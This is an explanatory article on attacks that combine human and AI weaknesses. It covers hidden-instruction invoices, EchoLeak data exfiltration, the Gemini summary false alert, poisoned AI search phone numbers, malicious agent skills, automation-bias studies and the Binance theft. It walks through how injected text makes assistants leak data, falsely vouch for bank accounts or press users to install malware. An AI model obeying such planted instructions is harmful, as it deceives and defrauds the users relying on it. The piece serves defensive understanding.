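# Attacks that combine human weaknesses and AI weaknesses, and why they are hard to assess

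## What counts as an attack on people and AI together?

An attacker can get into an organisation by deceiving its staff. Now that companies give staff AI assistants that read email, search files and prepare transactions, an attacker can also get in by manipulating the assistant. Some attacks do both, and need a weakness in a person and a weakness in an AI system to succeed.

In an invented case, an accounts clerk uses an AI assistant that opens incoming invoices, reads them and prepares the payments. A thief takes over a regular supplier's mailbox and emails an invoice containing text that the clerk does not see on the screen but the assistant reads. The text instructs the assistant to send the money to a different bank account and to describe that account as already checked. The assistant prepares the payment and adds a note saying the account has been checked. The clerk, who has approved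 many of the assistant's proposals and never found one wrong, approves this one, and the money goes to the thief.

### The terms, applied to the invoice

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can try to enter or influence it. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also includes points where an attacker can try to take data out. The company's inbox is part of the attack surface, and so is the assistant, because it acts on what it reads. The clerk is also part of it, although a diagram of the company's computer network would leave the clerk out.

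Human risk is the chance that a person's error, deception, fatigue or misuse of access leads to a security loss. Attackers have long exploited human weaknesses through social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring a person into an action that helps the attacker. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) lists the psychological tactics as authority, urgency, commitment (people like to stay consistent with what they have already agreed to) and social proof (people do what others seem to be doing). In phishing, a familiar example, the attacker sends a message that imitates someone the victim trusts in order to obtain a password, a click or a bank transfer. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) reports that social engineering was the second most common pattern of data breach in Verizon's 2025 report, at 17%.

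Some researchers now extend the term "social engineering" to attacks on AI. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* tests whether an agent goes on to act after a swindler has drawn it into conversation, and counts the money lost. This usage blurs the difference between deceiving a person and manipulating a model, so it is clearer to keep the term for attacks on people.

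The clerk's assistant is an AI agent, an AI model that acts through tools, for example by sending email or running commands. NIST (2025), a survey of attacks on AI systems, describes agent software as a loop that prompts a model, uses the output to choose and call a function, and puts the result into the next prompt. Anything the function returns, including an email, becomes part of what the model responds to.

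Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the model's own user and types the text in. The invoice email is an indirect prompt injection, because a third party put the text in content that the model reads. NIST traces the problem to generative models taking in data and instructions through the same channel, and adds that the person harmed is often the model's own user, as in the clerk's case.

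The clerk then approves the agent's proposal, which is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) connects this bias with the mental work that an agent saves its user, and notes that fluent, confident wording makes an agent's suggestions persuasive even when they are malicious. The clerk's mistake is understandable, because an agent would save no time if every proposal needed a full check.

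Companies can measure weaknesses in both people and AI. They usually test staff with phishing simulations, which are harmless fake attack messages, and measure the share of staff who fall for them. For AI systems, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal in a test. AgentDojo, a widely known test suite for agents, plants hostile instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. It then runs checks specific to each task to see whether the attack succeeded, as Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) explain in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*.

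A company could run both tests and still know little about what would happen to the invoice. The simulation measures how the clerk treats a suspicious email, and the attack success rate measures how often the assistant goes wrong. The outcome also depends on the clerk's conditional miss rate, which is the probability that a person fails to stop a harmful action given that the AI has been compromised or is wrong.

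### The removal test

A combined attack is one that needs both a human weakness and an AI weakness, or in which one makes the other easier to exploit. An analyst can test for this by imagining each weakness removed in turn. If the attack would fail or become harder in both cases, it is a combined attack.

If the clerk phones the supplier about every change of bank details, the payment stops, even if the hidden text completely controls the assistant. If instead the assistant treats the contents of an email purely as information and never as instructions, the thief can still write to the clerk and ask for the change, as swindlers did before there were assistants. But the clerk then receives only an outside request, without a note from the office's own software that the account has passed a check. The fraud is harder but still possible, so the second "no" is correct only because of the words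 "as easily".

That makes the test a matter of degree. "Weakness gone" has to mean a realistic improvement, such as the phone call. A clerk who never made mistakes would stop almost every attack in which a clerk has a say, so imagining one would not help classify attacks.

A small change in the set-up can also reverse the test's answer. *OWASP FinBot Lab*, a security workshop (Oakley and Modalavalasa, 2026), gives the example of an agent that approves a $50,000 invoice because the description says the chief financial officer approved it in advance. The trick is similar to the one in the invented case, but here the agent itself approves the invoice. There is no clerk whose weakness could be removed, so the attack is on the AI alone.

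### AI as weapon and AI as target

A cloned-voice scam fails the test for a different reason. Suppose a criminal uses a generative model to copy a managing director's voice, then calls a finance employee and persuades them to make a transfer. The attack exploits the employee's trust in the voice, but it doesn't exploit any AI weakness. The criminal's model worked as the criminal intended, and the company's own AI systems, if it has any, played no part.

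*Exploiting AI for Attacks* (Schröer, Pajola and colleagues, 2025) uses "offensive AI" to mean AI used to attack any target, as with cloned voices and AI-written phishing, and "adversarial AI" to mean attacks on AI itself.

An attacker may first jailbreak a commercial chatbot, bypassing its safety rules, and then use it to prepare a phishing campaign. This exploits a weakness in an AI system, but the system isn't the victim's. Fixing the chatbot would probably not protect the victim much, since Schröer and colleagues also list unrestricted models, such as WormGPT, that criminals can obtain as a service. For a company assessing its own exposure, the AI weaknesses that matter to the test are those in the systems its staff use.

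An ordinary fake login page involves no AI. An employee follows a link to a copy of the company's sign-in screen and types in a password, and fixing every weakness in the company's AI systems would not prevent this. But if the password gives the thief access to the company's AI assistant, and the assistant readily finds and hands over files that the thief could hardly have located by hand, the theft starts to look like a combined attack.

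### EchoLeak: an AI weakness without a human one

EchoLeak is a contrasting case in the opposite direction. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, and is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Researchers at Aim Security built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on June 11.

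*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded like normal business text. Later the employee asks Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieves the email along with other material for its answer. Following the instructions, it puts confidential details in the web address of an image. The employee's program loads the image automatically, and the request for the image carries the details to the outsider. A trust boundary is a line in a system diagram where data or commands pass between parties with different rights. The attack breaches one because the outsider had no right to read the company's files but could steer a program that did.

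The employee does take part in this, since Reddy and Gujral assume a victim who at least occasionally uses Copilot. But the removal test applies only to weaknesses, and asking the assistant a question is using it as the company intended. Even the most careful employee would have lost the same data. The entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) also lists user interaction as "none". It records two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers, so EchoLeak is good evidence that such an attack was possible but does not show how often criminals use it.

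*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a related flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. The data leaked from OpenAI's side, so the user's browser might hold no trace of the leak. The programmer Willison (2025) expects the same trouble wherever a system combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out, and he does not list human error as a condition.

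EchoLeak would have been a combined attack if it had required the employee to click on a link. The researchers' demonstration did require this before they found a way to use images instead. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product that worked in much this way. A phishing email carried the prompt injection, Copilot retrieved sensitive information from the inbox, and its answer contained a link with the information invisibly attached. When the employee clicked on the link, the information went to the attacker. That flaw came to light in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it in July. The attack needed both the injection to produce the link and the click to send the data. Whether clicking on a link from one's own company's assistant counts as a weakness is debatable, since most people have had no reason to distrust such an assistant, but the employee is still deceived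 into helping the attacker.

OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, puts the two kinds of failure under different headings, though the invoice case belongs under both. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives EchoLeak as an example of "Agent Goal Hijack", and puts polished explanations that lead human operators to approve harmful actions under "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation".

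### Three forms of combined attack

Combined attacks differ in where the attacker starts and in what the person does.

In one kind of attack, the attacker manipulates an AI system, and its output then misleads someone who relies on it. Li and colleagues call this agent-mediated deception. In one of their examples, a hidden note in a résumé biases an AI hiring assistant, and through it the hiring decision. They see two differences from phishing. First, people have reason to wonder whether an unexpected email is safe, but after handing a task to an agent they mostly wonder whether it is done. Second, the falsehood comes from a tool the person chose to use, so defences against strangers do not apply.

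**Some attacks reach the AI through a person.** The attacker first deceives a person to gain access to an AI system or influence over it. An employee might give away a login, or connect the assistant to a service that the attacker controls. Baek and colleagues observe that attackers can exploit trust between humans and agents in both directions. The deception may be old-fashioned, but deceiving one employee may now expose much more, because a single agent can have access to email, files and payments.

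Many agents rely on a person to catch the AI's mistakes. Before a risky step, the agent shows a permission prompt, which asks the person to approve its next action. This safeguard is weakened by approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many prompts. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of threats to the agent software OpenClaw, describes consent turning from a deliberate judgement into a mechanical reaction. It also describes the opposite problem, in which an agent takes a high-risk action without asking anybody. Adding more prompts addresses that problem but worsens approval fatigue.

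The forms overlap. The clerk both believes a misleading note (the first form) and gives the approval that was supposed to catch the error (the third). Real attacks may also chain the forms. A thief might get one employee's password with a fake login page, then use the password to leave a doctored document where the company's AI assistant will read it. The assistant then passes the false information to a second employee, whose approval releases the money.

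*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that attackers target the weakest link, whether it is AI or conventional software, and that components that are secure individually can be vulnerable together. The paper is about machines, but its argument also applies to people. The second employee in this chain may never have fallen for a phishing email, but the thief doesn't need to send one.

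## How can an AI system be used to deceive the person who relies on it?

An attacker can mislead someone through an AI system by planting a false claim, or an instruction to make one, in something the system reads, such as an email, a web page or an add-on. The system then repeats the claim in an answer, or acts on it and asks its user to help. The user reads it in the same window and the same polished prose as the assistant's correct answers.

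Phishing training teaches people to check a message for an unfamiliar sender, odd spelling or a link to a strange address. An AI summary of the same message may show none of these signs, because the assistant has rewritten the attacker's text and dropped the sender's address. The person is mostly left to judge the assistant instead, and because it is usually right, they trust the messages it summarizes, including the attacker's.

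Researchers and journalists documented four versions of this between July 2025 and February 2026. At least two of them had real victims.

### A false alert in an email summary

In July 2025, 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, published a flaw in Gemini for Workspace, the assistant in Google's office programs. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a demonstration submitted by an outside researcher. The attacker's email contained an instruction formatted so that a human reader would not see it. When the recipient asked Gemini to summarise the email, Gemini ended the summary with a warning that the recipient's Gmail password had been compromised and a phone number to call.

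The attack needs no link or attachment, and its text looks harmless to spam filters. But it works only if the victim requests a summary, believes the warning, calls the number and then gives something away to whoever answers, which is partly why Figueroa rates the risk as moderate. According to Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought*, Google said nobody had yet used the trick in a real attack. Researchers had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024 and Google had published countermeasures, but this one still worked.

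This counts as a combined attack under the removal test. Gemini would not add the alert if it never followed instructions in an email, and the alert would not fool a recipient who knew that Google doesn't deliver security alerts through email summaries. Figueroa recommends teaching staff that these summaries are not authoritative security alerts. Someone very good at spotting suspicious emails could still not know this, because it concerns what the tool is for.

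### A false phone number in a search answer

The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) describes how Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas, was deceived when he needed a shuttle to a cruise ship. He couldn't find Royal Caribbean's phone number in the company's app, so he searched Google and called a number in the AI Overview, the AI-written answer that Google shows with some search results. The person who answered knew the prices and pick-up points for shuttles in Venice, had plausible explanations for the fees, and offered to waive some of them. Rivlin agreed to pay $768 by credit card. When two bogus charges appeared the next day, he cancelled the card and got the charges reversed.

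Scammers typically plant such numbers by writing on review sites and message boards that a number they control belongs to a well-known company. If enough pages repeat the claim, a search engine or chatbot may repeat it too. The Washington Post's reporter and the search analyst Mike Blumenthal found that Google and ChatGPT gave the number that had fooled Rivlin as the customer service line of other cruise companies. Google said it had acted on several of the examples. OpenAI said many of the pages behind ChatGPT's answer seemed to be gone, but ChatGPT's information could take time to update.

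In December 2025 the security company Aurascape reported the same thing happening to airlines. Perplexity, an AI search engine, labelled a scam call centre as an official hotline, and Google's AI Overview returned several fraudulent numbers for Emirates. Aurascape's lead researcher, Qi Deng, said that attackers are quietly rewriting the web content that AI systems read.

The AI weakness in these cases is that the system treats a claim as reliable because many pages repeat it. The attacker doesn't need prompt injection. A forum post with a false phone number contains no instruction for the model to follow, so a defence that blocks such instructions wouldn't stop it. Blumenthal and another search specialist, Lily Ray, told The Washington Post that Google already has databases of vetted business information and should take phone numbers only from those.

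### A harmful command in a shared chatbot conversation

Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* describes an infection that the security company investigated on 5 December 2025. A Mac user had searched Google for a way to clear disk space. One of the top results led to a conversation on ChatGPT's real website, with numbered steps, reassuring language and a command to paste into the computer's terminal. The user pasted the command, which installed AMOS, a program that steals passwords, cryptocurrency and files.

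ChatGPT had produced the conversation in response to the attacker's prompts, not the victim's. As Engadget's *Hackers tricked ChatGPT, Grok and Google into helping them install malware* explains, the attacker prompts a chatbot to recommend the command, makes the chat public and pays to promote it on Google. Huntress attributes the high placement to manipulated search rankings, but payment seems the simpler explanation. The Eclectic Light Company's *How online search and AI can install malware* (2025) reports that the same search returned the ChatGPT link at the top of the sponsored results. Huntress also found near-identical conversations on the site of Grok, another chatbot, and got similar results for several wordings of the question.

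Victims of Mac malware usually have to click past a series of security warnings. Huntress notes that this attack required only a search, a click and a copy-and-paste, all normal ways to get technical help. The one remaining warning sign was that the malware's prompt for the user's "System Password" didn't look like Apple's. By then the user expected a maintenance task to need a password, and typed it in.

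This case fits the definition of a combined attack least well of the four. Nobody manipulated an assistant that the victim was using, and if the victim had asked ChatGPT directly, the answer would probably have been harmless. If ChatGPT had refused to recommend the command, the attacker could still have published the same steps on an ordinary web page, but without the familiar format and the trusted web address. A refusal would have made the attack harder without preventing it, so the case meets only the second half of the definition, where one weakness makes another easier to exploit. Huntress advises people not to extend their trust in a platform to whatever its users publish there.

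### An agent that asks its user to install malware

Users of the agent software OpenClaw can add "skills", which are files of instructions that the agent reads to do a new kind of task. The security company Trend Micro found 39 skills that falsely listed an extra program as a requirement, and the program was again AMOS. An agent that followed one of these skills would visit a website, fetch the installation instructions, and either carry them out or ask its user to.

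The outcome depended on the model running the agent. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, Trend Micro saw the agent either install the program silently or keep prompting the user to install it. With the more advanced Claude Opus 4.5, the agent detected the trick and stopped. Even after a silent installation, the attack still needed the user to enter their password in a fake dialogue box. A further prompt asked for permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager, which some OpenClaw users might already have granted.

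Because the prompts persist, they are harder to ignore than a false alert or a false phone number. The agent presents the installation as the only way to complete the task the user requested. A user who refuses must give up the task or find another way to do it.

Trend Micro gives no number of victims, and the figures on scale cover only malicious skills. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed from OpenClaw's first weeks, and that Koi Security documented 341 malicious skills. The 39 skills overlap heavily with Koi's 341, so adding the two counts would count many skills twice.

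### Is this only phishing by another channel?

This is largely ordinary fraud. The victims lose what phishing victims have always lost, and the swindler on the phone still has to be convincing. False phone numbers also predate AI search answers. In *Don't trust Google for customer service numbers. It might be a scam*, Ovide (2024) found apparent impostors of Delta and Coinbase high up in ordinary Google results, and reported that people who knew Google well had needed about 22 minutes to get a bogus business number into a prominent spot. Rivlin could easily have called the same swindler without using AI. The best protection is still to confirm a number or a request through a source that the attacker can't influence.

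The objection is weaker for the false Gemini alert and the OpenClaw skills, because in both the AI did something that a phishing email can't do. Gemini turned a stranger's text into what looked like a notice from Google. A suspicious recipient who opened the original email to check would have found nothing wrong with it. The OpenClaw agent asked for the malware as a step in the user's own task.

Another difference is that the user starts the exchange. Rivlin looked for a number, the Mac user looked for help, and the Gemini user asked for a summary, which is the kind of delegation that Li and colleagues contrast with phishing. The usual advice to be wary of unexpected messages is still good, but it doesn't cover an answer someone asked for.

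More people can therefore stop the attack. A company that treats a false alert as ordinary phishing will send its staff on another training course. It could also remove invisible text from emails before the assistant reads them, or choose a model that stops when a skill requires a suspicious program, as Claude Opus 4.5 did. The people who run the phishing training may have no say in either decision.

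All this assumes that people do give AI advice more credit than it deserves.

### How often people follow wrong advice from AI

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on trust in AI advisers. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer, and after each discussion they could change their own answer. When the researchers compared AI advisers with human ones, participants trusted the AI 83% of the time and the humans 65% of the time. A good track record also helped the AI advisers more than it helped the humans. An attacker who manipulates an assistant benefits from the track record it has built up.

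The researchers also varied whether participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. Those who learned it trusted an always-right AI 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the always-wrong AI persuaded people 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were about equally persuasive. So participants needed an outside check to tell good advice from bad, because talking to the adviser wasn't enough.

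The questions were deliberately hard, and students in a trial run answered 47% correctly, slightly worse than guessing. People who know their subject should be harder to mislead. The accounts clerk in the invented invoice case knows the company's suppliers well, but has little basis for judging an unfamiliar bank account number and learns of a mistake only when the real supplier asks why nobody has paid.

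Expertise gives only limited protection against misleading AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

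| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made up the AI product and chose its error rate, so these percentages don't carry over to a working clinic. The comparison within each group is still striking, because even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong.

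A later randomised trial used a real language model and made consulting it optional. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

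Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those who received the planted errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top-choice diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points. These figures probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because only three of the six cases contained errors. If the scores average all six cases and the groups did equally well on the three without errors, the difference on the cases with errors was about twice as large.

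The researchers in that trial wrote the errors themselves instead of attacking ChatGPT. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) measured how easily an attacker can make a model give harmful medical advice. The study used 108 scripted patient conversations with prompt injection and 108 without, on three small commercial models. The attacks produced an unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 conversations (94.4%), compared with 3.7% of the conversations without an attack. When the scripted patient then asked about safety, the harmful recommendation persisted in 69.4% of the attacked conversations, so asking the assistant whether it is sure is a poor check.

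Lee and colleagues also tested three leading models of October 2025 on a single scenario, in which the attacker tries to make the model recommend thalidomide to a pregnant patient. The attack succeeded in five of five attempts each on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all three. The test also assumed that malicious code in the patient's browser altered messages on their way to the model, which gives an attacker far more access than being able only to send an email or post on a forum, and so makes the attack easier.

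No human took part in that study, so it measured how often the AI failed under attack. The physician trial measured the harmful effect on physicians of AI errors that did not require an attack. The two studies differ in their models, users and kinds of error, and neither measured how likely a physician would be to act on a recommendation that an attacker had manipulated.

The experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to measuring both halves together. They gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate, with the help of an agent that the test platform attacked while they worked. Only 8.6% of participants noticed the attack and 2.7% identified it correctly, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could recognise AI risks. IT specialists were often more susceptible than others, because they trusted the agent's procedure and paid less attention to its output.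 People who were habitually sceptical noticed attacks 39.5% more often, but so few participants noticed at all that most of the sceptics must still have missed the attack. Because the test platform planted the attacks, the study doesn't estimate how often an outsider would manage to plant one.

Noticing a problem may not protect the user either. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), some participants did security tasks with a chatbot that gave bad advice, such as turning off a computer's screen lock. Most of them recognised that advice as wrong. Five participants reported low trust in the chatbot and did not follow it, but four reported very low trust and completed the task anyway. These numbers are tiny. More worryingly, the chatbot meant to give good advice accidentally included some that it had invented. The participants who received this advice didn't question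 it, and the researchers found out only when they read the logs.

Some kinds of warning can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, apparently because people saw a warning as a sign of openness. They recommend warnings that interrupt the work and make checking easy. The traffic-light rating at least showed physicians which cases to check. It might work less well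 under attack if the text that misled the first model also reached the models that rated its recommendations.

### Overloading the machine and its operators together

An attacker can also exploit a person's reliance on AI without making the AI say anything false. *DDoD* (Tag, van Berkel and colleagues, 2023) proposes the idea of a "dual denial of decision" attack, which aims to exhaust an AI system and the people working with it at once.

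Tag and colleagues extend the idea of sponge attacks to human attention. A sponge attack uses inputs that look legitimate but take a model an unusual amount of computing to process. Shumailov and colleagues had earlier used one to raise the response time of Microsoft's online translator from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. Many organisations let software decide the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a person. An attacker who can lower the software's confidence in ordinary cases can make it pass those on too. At an automated passport gate, for example, border officers would face a growing queue of travellers whom the gate couldn't verify, and would have less time for everything else.

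The attack requires a machine that is easy to confuse and people whose attention runs out. A company can often rent more computing power within minutes, but it can't find trained staff that quickly. Tag and colleagues cite research showing that performance declines significantly during demanding tasks lasting 30 to 60 minutes, and they argue that overloaded people become more susceptible to other attacks. Approval fatigue, a related problem, can arise without an attacker.

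The software's low confidence can itself do harm. A clinician who sees an uncertain result from a normally reliable system may start to doubt a correct diagnosis or order unnecessary tests. People may also stop using a system that keeps referring decisions back to them, and then lose its help on the cases it handles well.

As countermeasures, Tag and colleagues suggest monitoring the workload of both staff and computers, and mixing in occasional cases with known answers to check whether people are still deciding well. They also suggest sensors that detect stress and attention, but acknowledge that having an AI system monitor its own users raises difficult questions. Their paper is a proposal with no experiments. Shumailov and colleagues' demonstration supports the part of the idea about machines, but Tag and colleagues leave it to future research to find out how vulnerable teams of people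 and AI are to the combined attack.

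## How can a deceived person open the way to an AI system?

An AI assistant at work usually acts with the access rights of the employee who uses it. When an accounts clerk asks for last month's invoices, the assistant opens the company's file store under the clerk's name and can retrieve any file the clerk is allowed to see. The file store checks which account the request comes from, but it can't check who typed the request.

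A thief who takes over the clerk's account or computer can therefore use the assistant too. The thief doesn't need to manipulate the model, because the requests appear to come from the person it is supposed to obey. Even an assistant that ignored every instruction hidden in an email would probably carry out the thief's requests.

A thief who steals an account gains its rights, and an AI tool can make the account more valuable. The tool can find files for the thief, and it may also have more rights than the person using it. A company that wants one tool to serve several departments may give the tool its own account, with access to all their systems. Someone using a stolen employee account could then use the tool to reach systems that the employee could never open directly. Computer scientists call a program that uses its authority for the wrong person a confused deputy, and they knew about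 the problem long before AI agents existed.

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and used one of the company's own AI tools in the process. It is still unclear how much the tool helped them.

### The Binance theft

Most public information about the theft comes from an incident report that Binance published five days later, on 3 November. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* follows that report closely.

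The attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet systems team wanted to install a popular AI coding tool. He first downloaded Homebrew, a program for installing other software on Macs, but got a version that the attackers had tampered with. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* reports that, according to a person familiar with the incident who spoke to Reuters, the attackers had advertised their version, which put it above the real one in the search results. The promoted ChatGPT conversation that infected a Mac user in December 2025 reached its victim in much the same way. Binance's security team noticed the infection, replaced the engineer's computer and changed his login details.

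The coding tool served only as bait, and nothing in Binance's account suggests that it was faulty. An engineer looking for any other popular program could have met a similar advertisement. The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, nevertheless attributes the hack to the practice of having AI write software.

In September the attackers approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a project director contacted him through a legitimate recruitment site. He had one interview with a supposed HR representative and another with the supposed chief executive of a company that didn't exist. Landymore writes that the second interview took place by text, while most other accounts describe a video call. The attackers also showed him a social media account with personal photos and videos.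 Binance said it had not seen such an advanced deception before. Finally, the attackers asked him to download a coding test onto his work computer. The test contained malware that Binance's security software didn't detect.

On 20 October the attackers used that computer and an internal Binance AI tool to gain control of two more engineers' computers, one belonging to the engineer from June and the other to a developer of wallet software. On the first they found a token, a digital pass that let its holder install new programs on Binance's servers. The Block and Help Net Security say the attackers gained control of the two engineers' computers, while some other news reports say it was their "wallets". The first account fits the rest of the story better, since the money didn't move for another nine days.

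On 29 October, the attackers logged in to the wallet developer's computer with details stolen from the June engineer and ran a malicious program. It gave them access to the service that authorises Binance's transactions, so they could start transfers outside the normal withdrawal process. Within four minutes they had taken 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, from five wallets connected to the internet. They then took Bitcoin and other currencies. Binance suspended withdrawals, but that alone couldn't stop the transfers, and the last one went through nearly four hours after the first.

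The attackers took about $6.34 billion, more than four times the previous record for a cryptocurrency theft. By 3 November Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of it, and Binance promised to cover its customers' losses. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking group. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that North Korea denies it.

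### What the June clean-up could not undo

Binance dealt with the June infection in the usual way, and nothing in its account suggests that the attackers kept any access to the engineer's computer. But they had already learned what his job was and who his colleagues on the wallet team were, and they could still use that information after any passwords were changed.

The names mattered because only a limited number of engineers could reach the wallets directly. IBTimes UK's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interview and Malicious Ad* (2026) points out that the attackers now knew whose computers were worth breaking into. In October they again targeted the engineer they had attacked in June, and his computer, presumably the replacement, held the token they needed. He may have done nothing wrong the second time, since the attackers reached him through a colleague's computer and the AI tool.

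It is less certain that the attackers used the June information to find the engineer they approached with the sham job offer. His profile on the recruitment site mentioned his experience at Binance, so they could have found him without that information. They also seem to have approached many people. Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, who stepped down as chief executive in 2023, said the attackers might have targeted 1,000 or more employees, according to The National's *Binance founder suggests security complacency before $6.3bn hack* (2026). The June information probably helped them most once they were inside the company and had to choose where to go next.

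A company that can't take the information back can still make it less useful. After June, Binance could have assumed that everyone on the wallet team was a target, and looked for permissions on their computers that would be dangerous if an attacker got them. If the token had required a second engineer's approval, finding it would have helped an attacker much less. Binance doesn't say in its account whether it considered anything like this.

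An internal AI assistant makes such information harder to protect. It is normal for an employee to ask one "Who looks after this system?", so an attacker who controls any employee's computer might get the same names without infecting a computer on the wallet team.

### A lure that discourages reporting

Security experts and governments had warned about fake job interviews for years. Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that these warnings may not have helped much, because a fake coding interview involves the same tasks as a real one. Candidates expect to download code, run it and add outside software. Segal thinks that anyone who offers a reliable way to spot the fakes is guessing, even though his own company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in Zoom calls.

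He recommends instead that people never run unfamiliar code on a work computer. They can run it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they delete afterwards. This works even when the candidate suspects nothing. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra puts the responsibility on the employer, which can restrict what staff download and run on company laptops. Both measures matter more when the laptop has an AI tool, because any malware that gets in may be able to use the tool.

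Segal also points out that an employee who becomes suspicious after a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to a job search on a company laptop. Segal has no information that this happened at Binance, but the problem would exist at any company. He suggests that companies could easily address it by announcing in advance that they won't punish anyone who reports such a mistake.

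An ordinary phishing simulation could easily miss this form of human risk. Employees lose nothing by reporting a fake parcel notice, so even if they report one quickly, their company could be wrong to expect them to report a fake recruiter as promptly.

### What Binance's report leaves out

Binance's report doesn't name the internal AI tool or explain how the attackers used it. It lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among their techniques, which could mean that they altered the tool, broke into it or simply gave it requests. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* refers to a flaw in the tool, but the passages it quotes from Binance don't mention one. Binance has since rebuilt the tool, according to The Tribune's *Binance reveals fake recruitment interviews, compromised AI tool used*, but it rebuilt or replaced every system the attack touched, so the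 rebuild reveals little about what was wrong with the tool.

Binance may have good reasons for its silence. The investigation is still going on, an independent review will follow, and The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) quotes the company as saying it will keep some of its new security measures private. Binance also has an interest in making the attack sound sophisticated. It described the malware as "zero-day", which normally refers to a software flaw its makers don't yet know about. The vulnerability analyst Will Dormann replied that there is no such thing as zero-day malware, and that two employees had been persuaded to run malicious software that Binance's protection failed to detect. Binance's phrase about AI tooling deserves some of the same caution.

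At least four explanations fit what Binance has published. They lead to different answers under the removal test, which means judging, for each weakness, whether the attack would have failed or been harder without it.

| What may have happened on 20 October | What Binance's records would show | Combined attack? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool carried out actions on the colleagues' computers that the engineer's own account could not | Actions by the tool that went beyond the engineer's rights | Yes |
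| The tool helped the attackers find passwords or systems they could have found by hand | Searches by the tool within the engineer's rights | Yes, if the help made a real difference |
| The attackers altered the tool, and the colleagues trusted what it gave them | Changes to the tool, followed by colleagues running or approving its output | Yes, with a second human weakness |
| The attackers took a password from the tool's files and never used the model | No unusual requests to the model | No |

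The human weakness is the same in every row. If the second engineer had run the coding test on a separate machine, the attackers would have had to find another way in.

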